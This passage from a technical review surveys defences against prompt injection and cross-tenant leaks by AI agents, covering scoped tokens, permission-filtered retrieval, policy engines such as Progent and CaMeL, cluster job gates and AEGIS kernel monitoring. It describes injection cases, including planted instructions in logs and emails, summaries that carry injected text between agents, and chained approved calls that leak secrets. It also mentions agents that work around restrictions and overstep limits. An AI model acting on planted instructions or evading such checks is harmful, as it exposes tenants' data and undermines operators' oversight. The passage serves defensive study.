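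The conclusion follows from the steps, but it establishes only scope confinement, which a conventional server also achieves if it correctly checks each hotel number against the entitlement. For scope confinement, the main advantage of the new design is that it gives programmers fewer opportunities to make a mistake. That advantage is real, but it has little to do with prompt injection.

The five invariants alone may not help the manager with six hotels. If the token lists all six, a tool with no hotel argument returns tonight's arrivals at all six, and the agent receives data it didn't need from five of them. Baig and colleagues suggest that when a tool has to work on one hotel, an earlier tool should offer the permitted hotels for selection, and the server should check the choice. But if the agent makes that choice, planted text can influence it just as it influenced the hotel number.

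Protecting the task scope requires a credential issued for that scope. The manager could open one hotel in the ordinary booking screen, and conventional code behind the screen would request a token for that hotel alone and run the agent's session on it. For that session, *E(p)* contains a single hotel, and the three steps establish what the manager would want them to. For the operator with 40 tenants, the agent could reach 5,000 records instead of 200,000. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* shows a similar arrangement, in which the MCP server uses the current tenant's identity to obtain credentials limited to that tenant from AWS's access service.

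Baig and colleagues in effect used the narrower arrangement in their agent trials. The test account could reach three hotels, but they limited each session that used the new tool to one of them. The trials are therefore evidence for limiting a session to one hotel, which is stricter than the five invariants require.

The manager must choose the hotel outside the conversation with the agent. If the agent could request a token for a second hotel whenever it judged one necessary, it would again be choosing the tenant. Some administrative work has to cross tenants, however. Comparing two hotels, for example, then requires a new token and a rule about who may issue it.

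The design is also hard to transfer to a research cluster. Developers of a hotel service write their own tools and can remove the tenant argument from them. The usual tool on a cluster is a command shell, where the agent chooses a project every time it writes a file path. Baig and colleagues themselves warn that the tool interface is no longer the boundary once an agent has a shell or any other access to the material that determines its scope.

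### The cost in database time

A database finds one hotel's rows quickly by using an index, a sorted list of a column's values with pointers to the matching rows. For the condition "hotel = 7", it goes directly to the entries for 7. An account with several hotels needs a condition that covers all of them. The obvious one calls a function that checks whether the account's list contains the row's hotel number. The database can't use the sorted order to find the rows for which that function returns "true", so it runs the function on every entry.

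The database could still use the index if the list of hotel numbers were written directly into the query. However, a stored view can't contain a list that differs for every user, so it has to read the list from the session. Baig and colleagues solved this by having the view convert the session's list into a small temporary table with one row per hotel, then join it to the large table. The database can then look up each hotel in the index.

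They timed the options on their largest indexed table with a scope of three hotels:

| How the query applies the scope | Median time |
|---|---|
| A function checks the list for each row | 5,781 ms |
| The list becomes a temporary table and a join | 101 ms |
| The query contains the list itself | 81 ms |

The function is 57 times slower than the join. In an earlier test, the join was faster than the written list, but the researchers had run each version in a separate block while other work was using the database. When they alternated the versions, the written list was faster. The join only helps if the tenant column has an index, which was true of about four fifths of the tables. One older table stored its tenant numbers as text, and comparing them with ordinary numbers again prevented an efficient lookup.

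The application module can write the list into its queries, but the production version was still slow because it adds other conditions. It took 452 ms for three hotels, against 65 ms for a query with only the list. Of the extra 387 ms, 346 ms came from a condition that excludes deleted bookings. The tenant index doesn't record which bookings are deleted, so the database has to fetch each candidate row to check.

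With more hotels, the module's query times jumped:

| Hotels in the scope | Application module | Database views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

When the scope reached somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels, the database's query planner, which chooses how to run each query, switched from the tenant index to the index on the deletion marker. It then did roughly the same large amount of work however many hotels were in the scope. Operators of big portfolios, who have the most data at risk, would wait the longest. Baig and colleagues think a combined index on tenant and deletion marker would remove most of the overhead and the jump, but they couldn't test this because they had only a read-only copy of the production database.

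The first row of the table applies to credentials limited to one hotel. Querying one hotel through the module took longer than querying ten, because the planner chose yet another method. The same query through the views was the fastest case measured. In this deployment, such credentials would therefore work well with database enforcement and rather badly with the module in use.

Avoiding reused connections also adds delay. Opening a new connection and setting its scope took 638 ms per request, about 21 times as long as a representative query. The measurements went through a virtual private network, so a server next to its database would lose much less time. At 15 hotels, the connection and the module's query together would take more than ten seconds, not counting the model's response. Baig and colleagues had called this delay negligible but withdrew the claim after measuring it. They now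 recommend keeping a pool of connections and resetting the scope each time, but haven't built this, because an error in the reset would cause the silent leak they were trying to prevent.

Strict filtering can also make answers wrong. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded, so the filter hid them from everybody. This leaks no data, but an agent asked for a total would report a figure far too low and have no indication that rows were missing.

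### Permission checks in document retrieval

A similar problem arises when agents search collections of documents. A typical system divides documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the passages closest in meaning to the user's question. This measure of closeness doesn't account for whether the user has permission to read a passage, so if finance and engineering share a collection, a finance employee's question about an engineering project will probably return engineering's documents.

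*Securing the Agent*, published in May 2026, states the missing condition formally. For a question *q* from user *u*, the search should return document *d* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

where *θ* is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy. Ordinary retrieval applies only the relevance condition.

The researchers tested each of four configurations with the 300 cross-tenant questions and 90 injection attempts described earlier. The search either checked permissions or didn't, and the loop that runs the agent's tools was either in the user's client software or on the server. They counted a leak whenever the search returned at least one passage the user wasn't allowed to see.

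| Agent's loop | Permission check | Questions that leaked | Injection attempts that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |

Without the check, plain questions leaked data more often than injections did. An attacker gained nothing by writing "ignore your instructions", and such wording may have made the question less similar to the documents. The absence of leaks with the check isn't very surprising, since a working filter should prevent them. The test used a simple substitute for a real login system and assumed that all documents had correct ownership labels, and a real deployment could fail on either point.

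The case for running the agent's loop on the server rather than in the client rests on the threat model, not the test results. If the loop runs in the client, a malicious tenant can modify the client to call a version of the search that skips the permission check. Running the loop on the server prevents this, but in these tests it added about three seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load. The permission check itself added about 19 ms, so an operator whose tenants all trust one another might reasonably keep the check and leave the loop in the client.

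The check uses everything the user is permitted to see, as the hotel design does. If an employee belongs to both finance and engineering, engineering documents can still turn up in a finance task unless the session's credential covers only finance.

The timing of the check also affects how useful the search is. Some databases can't filter during the search, so the software retrieves the closest passages from all tenants and then discards the forbidden ones. In a large shared collection, it may discard nearly everything it retrieved. *Securing the Agent* found that 100% of the relevant passages reached the top five results in a collection of 100 passages, 10% in one of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000. No forbidden passage got through at any size, but a search that misses 99.8% of the relevant passages is useless, and an operator would be tempted to turn the filter off.

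Databases that filter during the search avoid this loss. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) put documents, permissions and search in a single PostgreSQL database and tested it on 50,000 documents. It reported no cross-tenant leakage and 74% lower latency for searches limited to one tenant than the usual combination of a specialised search database, a separate store for permissions and a cache.

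Filtering during the search should also stop an attack that Gaire and colleagues describe, in which a tenant words a query so that its numerical form is close to that of another tenant's private documents. This filtering does not protect shared caches, and *Securing the Agent* excludes attacks on caches and response times from its threat model.

A more expensive solution is for tenants to share almost nothing. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, from January 2026, describes a system that gives each tenant its own model instance and document database. It reports 55 tests of this arrangement. In 35 of them, the researchers tried to get into the document databases with guessed or leaked passwords, and two attempts succeeded. The other 20 tests each checked a log entry visible to a tenant, and two of those entries exposed data they shouldn't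 have.

The paper combines these into a 92% success rate for the defence. That figure isn't very informative, because it mixes attempts at guessing passwords with entries in a log, and a weak password would be a problem under any architecture. The evidence on prompts is weaker still. The abstract presents the 55 tests as covering prompt-based leakage, but the appendix describing them excludes prompt attacks. The paper also reports that no attack prompts succeeded, but doesn't say how many were tried.

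Giving each tenant its own model instances is also expensive. *Securing the Agent* estimates that the hardware for a large model can cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars per instance. A company with 50 tenants and three models would need 150 instances. *Securing the Agent* would instead let all the tenants share three, arguing that a model can't disclose a document that never enters its context. This reasoning fails if the company has trained a shared model on its tenants' documents, because the model may then reproduce parts of them without a search.

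## The case for limiting authority to the task

A token for one hotel limits whose records an agent can reach, but not what the agent can do with them. An agent asked to list tonight's arrivals might also be able to cancel the bookings, and might still be able to next month. Supporters of task-limited authority think least privilege should apply to each job instead of a whole program, so that an agent holds only the permissions its current job needs and loses them when the job ends.

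The main advantage of limiting an agent's authority to its task is that nobody has to recognise an attack. If an agent debugging project A has no permission to open project B, the read fails whether a planted instruction prompted it or the agent tried it unprompted. The same limit would have stopped many of the oversteps that Zhang and colleagues recorded with no attacker involved. AWS adds that agents can act before a person has time to intervene and may not understand unstated limits.

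The strictest version of this view allows agents only read access, or no administrative access at all. Six security agencies from five countries, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), come close to this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. At least one university computing centre forbids agents to submit or operate jobs unless a person approves each action, according to *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*.

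Read-only access protects well against deletion and sabotage but poorly against leaks between tenants, where the reading itself does the harm. Mandiant's testers needed the assistant's own authority only to read, so a read-only agent still needs limits on what it can read.

### Credentials that end with the job

On AWS's agent platform, an agent runs under an execution role whose permissions cover everything it does, and the operator can't narrow the role for a single run. AWS suggests requesting temporary credentials with a *session policy*, which can only take permissions away:

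effective permissions = role ∩ session policy

If the role covers 1,000 tenants but the session policy allows only one, the credentials give access only to that tenant. An agent can also use different credentials for each MCP connection, so that a tool for reading logs doesn't have permission to restart services.

In AWS's description, the agent itself requests the narrower credentials. That helps against mistakes, but a hijacked agent that can still reach the role's original credentials could use those instead. Zenity's researchers obtained the original credentials with a chat message. A safer design would have conventional software outside the agent hold the role, request the narrower credentials when the user starts the task and revoke them when it ends.

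Official and industry advice broadly agrees on limiting an agent's authority to its task. The NCSC recommends the minimum access for the shortest time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. CyberMaterial reports that the NCSC also recommends temporary credentials that an organisation can revoke after the task. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, calls its version "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as the minimum autonomy for a safe, bounded task. The security firm Aikido lists short-lived credentials and task-scoped permissions among the remedies for identity and privilege abuse, one of OWASP's ten risks for agents.

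The US standards institute, NIST, is further behind. Its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, published a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The project was still collecting comments in November, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), and had not yet produced practical guidelines.

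A short credential lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do later. It does little against an injection that acts during the job, or against thieves as fast as the ARTEX agents. A credential that lasts an hour but gives access to only one log is safer than one that lasts ten minutes and gives access to every tenant's database.

### A decision on every call

Credentials often can't express the limits of a task. For example, a cloud role may permit restarting services when the task only requires restarting one service once. A *policy engine*, a conventional program that sits between the agent and its tools, can enforce the narrower limit. It checks each call's tool name and arguments against a list of rules to decide whether the call may proceed. Under *default deny*, it refuses any call that no rule allows.

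In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance with three AWS specialists for companies that build or run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that they consider default deny at the tool call, which blocks any call not explicitly allowed, the most critical design pattern for securing agents. They recommend Cedar, a language for access rules, or Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. AWS offers Cedar rules in its agent platform, where a gateway evaluates every call outside the model's reasoning.

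Rittenhouse and Johnson also advise that an agent should never retrieve a record that its user couldn't open in the ordinary application. This is sound, but it still lets the agent retrieve everything the user can open, so the rules for each call have to be narrower.

The engine also has to make a new decision for each call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that received broad access when it started, partly for a third-party scheduling component. An attacker later compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on the old "allow" decisions to call account-management functions. Checking each call again would give the operator a chance to refuse it.

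In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because it can write anywhere in the file system. A rule allowing it to write only to the software it is patching would let it install the patch but prevent it from changing the logs.

Some actions are legitimate for the task but too damaging to allow automatically. Rittenhouse and Johnson send every high-impact action to a person, however confident the system is, and let low-impact actions run when confidence is high. People could not keep up if they had to approve every action by agents working at the pace of those on Harvard's cluster. The six agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and having a person approve high-stakes actions as well. The Sentry case is a reason to be wary of letting agents approve one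 another's actions.

### Keeping data, untrusted text and outlets apart

Rittenhouse and Johnson identify three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and communication with outside systems. An attacker needs the untrusted content to inject instructions and the outside communication to extract the data, so removing any one of the three capabilities prevents most leaks.

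An agent debugging a failed job has to read the log, which is untrusted, and usually some unpublished research. The easiest thing to remove is therefore its ability to send data outside the system. Blocking outside connections would inconvenience the many users whose agents download code, though a local copy of common packages would meet some of that need. On a shared system, "outside" also has to include any directory that other tenants can read. The connection to the model provider remains open unless the model runs on site.

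### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for an agent's tool use, because writing them by hand for every task would take too long. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments.

1. The model sees only the user's request and the available tools. It writes a policy that allows one action, searching for Alice's email.
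2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for three more tools, and an approver accepts them.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient, which requires no approval.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the engine blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then finishes the summary.

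The planted message could also persuade the model to propose a rule for sending email. To catch this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

The solver checks whether *P′* allows any call that *P* doesn't. If it does, the change is an expansion and requires approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow.

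On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules, attack success fell sharply:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Usefulness stayed about the same when expansions were accepted. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions were much like those of the proper tools. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human reviewer would have had little to do.

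The 1.0% result tests the solver less than it seems to, because Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion in that configuration to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it saw any untrusted text.

The solver also can't check whether a narrowing is correct. If an attacker had planted a false Slack name at step 3, the new rule would allow messages only to the attacker. It would still take effect automatically, because it would be narrower than the previous rule, which allowed messages to anyone.

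In the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues used a fixed policy that allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in every task. This is the test's biggest gap for shared systems, because in Progent a fixed rule takes precedence over the task's own rules. An operator who allowed all file reads this way could not then restrict the debugging agent to project A. Fixed rules are better suited to prohibitions, such as a ban on changing other tenants' permissions, because no task policy can override them.

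*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for leaving text outputs unprotected and for an update mechanism through which malicious tool results might loosen permissions. The solver prevents the second problem only if the approver refuses harmful expansions of those permissions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, and they also exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

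### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with the task of finding Bob's email address in a chat channel and sending him the time of a meeting.

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message. It never sees the channel's contents.
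2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the channel's messages in a variable.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a policy, and allows or refuses the call.

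A malicious message in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the message. It can still make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To prevent this, a policy can use the labels to block sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted source.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL reduced performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. The task success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

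They also found that CaMeL's protection fails when agents pass text to one another. In their example, a coordinator asks a database agent for information about job applicants, summarises it, and asks a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. All three agents run CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database has no effect on the database agent or the coordinator, but the summary carries it, and the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treats the whole request as coming from its user and adds a step that emails the data to an outsider.

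This result also complicates the advice to keep sensitive data, untrusted text and outside communication apart. The notification agent's tools only sent messages, but the coordinator's request gave it both sensitive data and untrusted text, so an operator has to apply the advice to the whole group of agents.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one slot for instructions and another for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains material from a tool result, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks per model in each configuration:

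| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. With those models, an operator would give up around 14 points in total to prevent attacks that rarely or never succeeded in this test. In return, the operator would get protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a fixed benchmark can't measure. The researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the zeros show only that attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, and data may still have gone to the wrong place.

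Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness: CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so a plan to disconnect a compromised machine might run for a long time before failing because nobody had approved the disconnection. Before any tool runs, their system, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a diagram of every possible path and uses a *model checker* to search the diagram for violations. If a path reaches the disconnection without approval, the planner receives that path as an example and can add the missing step. The translation simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe plan, and rules that depend on actual values can still be checked only when the plan runs.

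Debugging is awkward for all versions of CaMeL because the next step depends on the log's contents, which the planner can't read. The planner could prepare a branch for each common cause of failure, such as insufficient memory or a missing file, and let the quarantined model choose, but an unusual cause would have no branch. Planted text could also lead the model to choose the wrong branch, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. A branch that resubmits the job with more memory would therefore still need a limit on how often it runs.

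### Gates before the scheduler

On a cluster, the expensive decisions are job submissions, and several systems check them in advance. LARA-HPC, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, removes the agent's shell and submits only fixed job templates that have passed a trial run. Other gates restrict the operations an agent can request or cap its resources. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, by Alfredo Metere of the company Enclawed, argues that existing gates share three limits:

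- They stop watching once the scheduler accepts the job.
- An attacker who takes over the machine running the gate also removes the gate.
- Several let the language model choose resources within loose bounds, and none refuses a command it can't fully interpret.

Enclawed's gate reads the command and any batch script it refers to, then determines which program would run, on how many nodes, for how long and on whose account. The site's policy can list permitted programs, queues and accounts and set a total budget of computing time. The gate refuses a launch if part of the command is unclear, for example because a variable has no known value. The same command under the same policy always gets the same decision, so an auditor can check it later. However, a list that the operator leaves out imposes no limit, so the policy denies by default only where a list exists.

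In Metere's test, 16 agents attempted 24 program launches ordered by planted instructions. The gate denied all 24 because they broke its policy, and it allowed all 108 legitimate launches. Metere's company makes the product tested. The gate would still allow a planted launch if the program was permitted and the launch stayed within the limits on size and time.

The gate also doesn't check a job's input files or parameters, or whether the agent reports the results honestly. An agent could run the right program with a changed number and produce a plausible but false result. The more important limit for cross-tenant reads is that the gate checks launches, and opening a file isn't a launch, so a separate check has to decide whether the agent may read project B's files.

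### A policy for one failed job

Suppose that job 4127 in project A has failed and its owner asks an agent to find out why. The agent gets a few narrow tools instead of a shell, because a shell command can run a script that opens files the command never names. A policy for this invented task might be:

| Part of the policy | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Reads | The job's script, its output and error logs, and the input files named in the script |
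| Commands | Search and display those files; ask the scheduler about job 4127 |
| Commands with the owner's approval | Submit one test job on project A's account, using one node for at most ten minutes |
| Destinations | The owner's session, the model provider, and a report in project A's shared directory |
| Lifetime | Two hours, or until the owner closes the task |
| Anything else | Denied |

Conventional software could fill in much of this from the job number, since the scheduler typically records where the script and logs are.

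The agent asks to read the error log, and the engine allows the call because the file is on the list. Someone has planted a claim in the log that the cause of the error is in project B's files.

The agent asks to read a results file in project B. The engine refuses because no rule covers the file, even though the owner's account could open it. The engine has no information about the planted passage and doesn't need any. Before it decides, it must resolve the file's true location, because a link inside project A's directory could point to project B.

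The engine also allows the agent's request to save its report in project A's shared directory, because the directory is a permitted destination. But the report quotes a line containing the owner's access key from the job script, which only the owner can read. Everyone in project A can read the report and therefore the key.

The policy stopped the cross-project read and then let a secret out through two calls that were each within the rules.

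### Safe calls that add up to a leak

In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security found the same pattern in real products. He tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own code repositories, in configurations the vendors supplied or recommended. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how software approves a command because it only reads data, and a later stage then publishes the output by default. Meged argues that neither decision is wrong by itself but that together they disclose secrets. In his tests, Anthropic's pipeline disclosed secrets this way.

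Of the other two cases, OpenAI's is again a problem of combination, because the agent treated material written by one stage as trusted in the next. In Google's case, the software failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. Google's advisory gave this the maximum severity score of 10, but it is an ordinary defect and counts against one product more than against per-call policies.

The objection is still serious, because adding more rules of the same kind may not help. Anthropic fixed each of Meged's findings, and he says each fix showed where the new boundary was and so where to look next. A rule that checks only the current call can't account for where the call's contents came from.

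Rules that follow the data can. CaMeL's labels already record who may read each value. Let *R(x)* be the set of people allowed to read *x*. If a report draws on several sources, only people who may read all of them should see it:

*R*(report) = *R*(script) ∩ *R*(log)

The software then allows a write only if everyone who can read the destination belongs to *R*(report). In the example, *R*(script) contains only the owner and *R*(log) contains all of project A, so *R*(report) contains only the owner. More people can read the shared directory, so the write fails and the agent can save the report privately instead. The same rule would stop a pipeline from posting a secret in a public discussion. Meged likewise recommends checking trust again when a later stage uses the output.

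The labels have to be correct from the start. Shi and colleagues note that FIDES, another system that tracks data this way, requires someone to label the data sources in advance. Copying the labels from file permissions would be easy on a cluster, but some agents at Harvard opened files to every user, and labels copied from those permissions would mark private data as public.

Tracking is also too restrictive for an ordinary agent, which keeps everything it has read in one context. Once the agent has read the private script, the software must treat all the agent's later output as if it might contain information from the script. Even the sentence "the job ran out of memory" could be shown only to the owner until the owner approved its release. CaMeL avoids some of this by keeping values in separate variables, but with the loss of usefulness that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured.

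Labels protect secrets only on channels where software checks them. By his last round against Anthropic's pipeline, Meged was recovering secrets through a channel that involved no connection to an attacker, no writes and no logs. A label on the secret would have stopped him only if the designers had thought to have software check it on that channel.

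## The case for monitoring and confinement by the site operator

Progent and CaMeL work inside the agent's own software, and the hotel service can drop the hotel number from its tools because it writes those tools itself. The operator of a research cluster has less control over the agents. Users choose their own models, install their own coding agents and start them from a terminal, where the main tool is a shell that the operator can't remove. But the operator controls the kernel (the core of each machine's operating system), the scheduler, the login nodes and the accounts. Every agent on the cluster depends on these, so a control at this level also covers the scientist whose free model almost any attacker could redirect.

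### Banning agents or treating them as users

Zheng and colleagues argue that a cluster should neither ban agents nor treat them as ordinary users. A ban would give up benefits and be hard to enforce, because agents use the same shell, file system and scheduler commands as people. If the site treats agents as ordinary users, the problems the researchers measured at Harvard will grow as more scientists adopt agents.

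The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy comes close to banning agents. It lets an agent run commands that the user has reviewed and approved, but forbids agents that run unattended, submit jobs independently or start other agents. The university's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* defines a forbidden workflow as one in which an agent acts repeatedly, without approval of each action, until it reaches the user's goal. Many people use coding agents this way. NERSC, a US national supercomputing centre, warns that approval requests lose their meaning when users get too many. Still, a written rule requires no installation and gives staff clear grounds to stop an agent before it does any harm.

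Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, asks for one review per workflow instead of one per command. It asks that AI tools write workflow files for a person to check, and that they not submit or manage jobs directly.

Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* permits agents and makes the account holder responsible for whatever the agents do, including data loss and leaks. The rules for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, describe the user as "ultimately and unequivocally accountable". Such rules give people a reason to be careful, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim and may see no sign that anything is wrong.

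### What the Harvard researchers propose

Zheng and colleagues want clusters to treat agents as "first-class principals". A principal is a party that the system can identify and give permissions to. At present the cluster identifies both the student and the student's agent as the student, whichever one issues a command. If the agent had a separate identity that belonged to project A but not project B, ordinary file permissions would block the read in Li's example without anyone having to detect an injection.

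The paper doesn't explain how a site would issue such identities, and a user could still start an agent under a personal account. But it does give a good practical reason for having them. A site can't limit an agent's load on the file system by process, because each tool call starts a new process. Limiting it by account wouldn't make sense either, because one user may be running several agents alongside a legitimate parallel job.

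The second proposal is to put safety checks in the system beneath the agent, since agents tend to work around restrictions. A hook could inspect each shell command before it runs and reject a few clearly unsafe ones, such as those that contain a password or open a shared directory to everyone. A script can have the same effect as a rejected command, so the researchers also point to kernel features such as Landlock, which limits the files a program can reach. How to combine the two without blocking legitimate science remains an open question.

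They also suggest marking text that comes from outside, along with any decision it influences. A privileged action, such as changing permissions, would then need authority from an unmarked source. This is hard for an operator to implement because the influence happens inside the model's context, which the operator can't observe from the cluster. The operator could only mark the whole session once it had read an outside file. Most of Harvard's users with agents fetch code or data from outside, so most sessions would probably end up marked, and users could tolerate the rule only for a small number of actions.

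The proposal is to detect and redact secrets in command output, logs, shell histories and requests to model providers. Redaction would have to avoid leaving keys exposed without removing so much that it breaks legitimate work. Requests to model providers leave the cluster encrypted, so redacting them would also require support from the agent's software. Third-party extensions would have to declare the access they need, and the site would admit them under its own policy instead of letting them inherit all the user's permissions.

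Because agents keep rediscovering failures that other users' agents have already solved, the researchers propose a memory that a laboratory or the whole cluster could share. This could make cross-tenant exposure worse. The researchers acknowledge that useful operational notes may be mixed with unpublished ideas, private data and credentials. A planted note in a cluster-wide memory could also reach every research group's agents.

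The researchers built none of these controls. They present them as a research agenda.

### Aalto's guidance and similar advice

Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* is more modest and already in use. Aalto asks people who connect to its Triton cluster with coding tools to use a separate login server. If agents overload that server, people on the ordinary one can keep working. If a login node becomes unstable, staff stop agent processes without notice before trying a reboot. The guidance also offers rules to copy into an agent's instructions, though the model may not follow them. They include asking before deleting files or submitting jobs, and waiting at least 15 seconds between queries to the scheduler.

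Aalto University warns that choosing a project directory doesn't necessarily keep an agent out of the user's home directory, and tells users to test what their sandbox settings block. For stronger isolation, it recommends a container that exposes only the necessary project directories. An agent debugging project A in such a container couldn't read project B's files. The container doesn't make it safe to send project A's data to a model provider, so Aalto tells users to keep sensitive data away from agents altogether. But the container is optional, and the users who most need one may be the least likely to set it up.

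NERSC recommends a different default for its Perlmutter system, where the agent may write only inside its working directory but can read everything the user can read. This addresses the worry about deleted files but not cross-tenant reads. NERSC presents the wide read access as useful because the agent may need files elsewhere for context. For users who want to run an agent without approval prompts, NERSC suggests a container with no network access and read-only access to the shared files the agent needs.

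An operator can also supply the settings itself. Purdue RCAC, Purdue University's research computing centre, publishes configurations that deny the most dangerous operations to common agents. *Hello Computer* (Lentner, 2026) describes system-wide files there that give every agent information about the cluster before its first turn. Lentner's working hypothesis is that agents are "mostly harmless" if the site shapes their context. This may prevent mistakes about queues and software modules, but adding text to the context is a weak defence against prompt injection.

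### How AEGIS watches an agent

Li and colleagues assume that some injections will succeed. Their system, AEGIS, compares an agent's actions with what its task should involve and responds when the two differ.

The comparison needs a *constraint profile*, a list of what the agent may do during one job. It covers files and data volumes, network destinations, tools, running time and memory, and whether data may pass to other projects or agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the Slurm job ID, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

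On each compute node, a monitor records the agent's *system calls*, which are its requests to the operating system's kernel. The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. It watches six calls, which open, read and write files, connect to network addresses, send data, and start programs. Because the kernel handles every one of these calls, the monitor can record actions that the agent's own software leaves out of its log. Once a second, the monitor signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a central *verifier*.

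Monitoring of this kind is well established. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls for agents, lists Tetragon and Falco, which keep similar records for programs in general. It also describes AgentSight, which intercepts the traffic between an agent and its model and matches it to kernel events. This could help show why an agent opened a file, but it would also let the site read its scientists' conversations with their agents. AEGIS adds to this kind of monitoring by comparing an agent's activity with its task.

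The verifier checks each bundle against the profile and grades any violation. It also keeps a record of file and network activity by all the agents it monitors. If one agent writes to a path and another reads from it shortly afterwards, the verifier can raise an alert, even when each agent's behaviour looks normal alone. This addresses the case in which one hijacked agent collects data and a second one sends it out. AEGIS then responds through Slurm at one of four levels:

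| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Remove its access to shared storage |
| Severe | Suspend the job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials |

In the debugging example, the profile would cover project A only. When the agent opens a file in project B, the kernel allows it because the user has permission to open that file. The monitor includes the event in its next bundle, and the verifier reports a violation. By then the file's contents may already be in the model's context, and the agent may have sent them to its model provider in the next request.

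AEGIS would miss many of today's agents because its monitors run on compute nodes and its profiles are tied to Slurm jobs. The agents observed in the Harvard study were on login nodes, and Aalto's coding agents also run on a login server. To monitor such agents with AEGIS, a site would have to move them into scheduled jobs. Zheng and colleagues also suggest running agents as scheduled jobs, but so that the cluster could suspend an agent during maintenance and resume it later.

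### How well AEGIS performed

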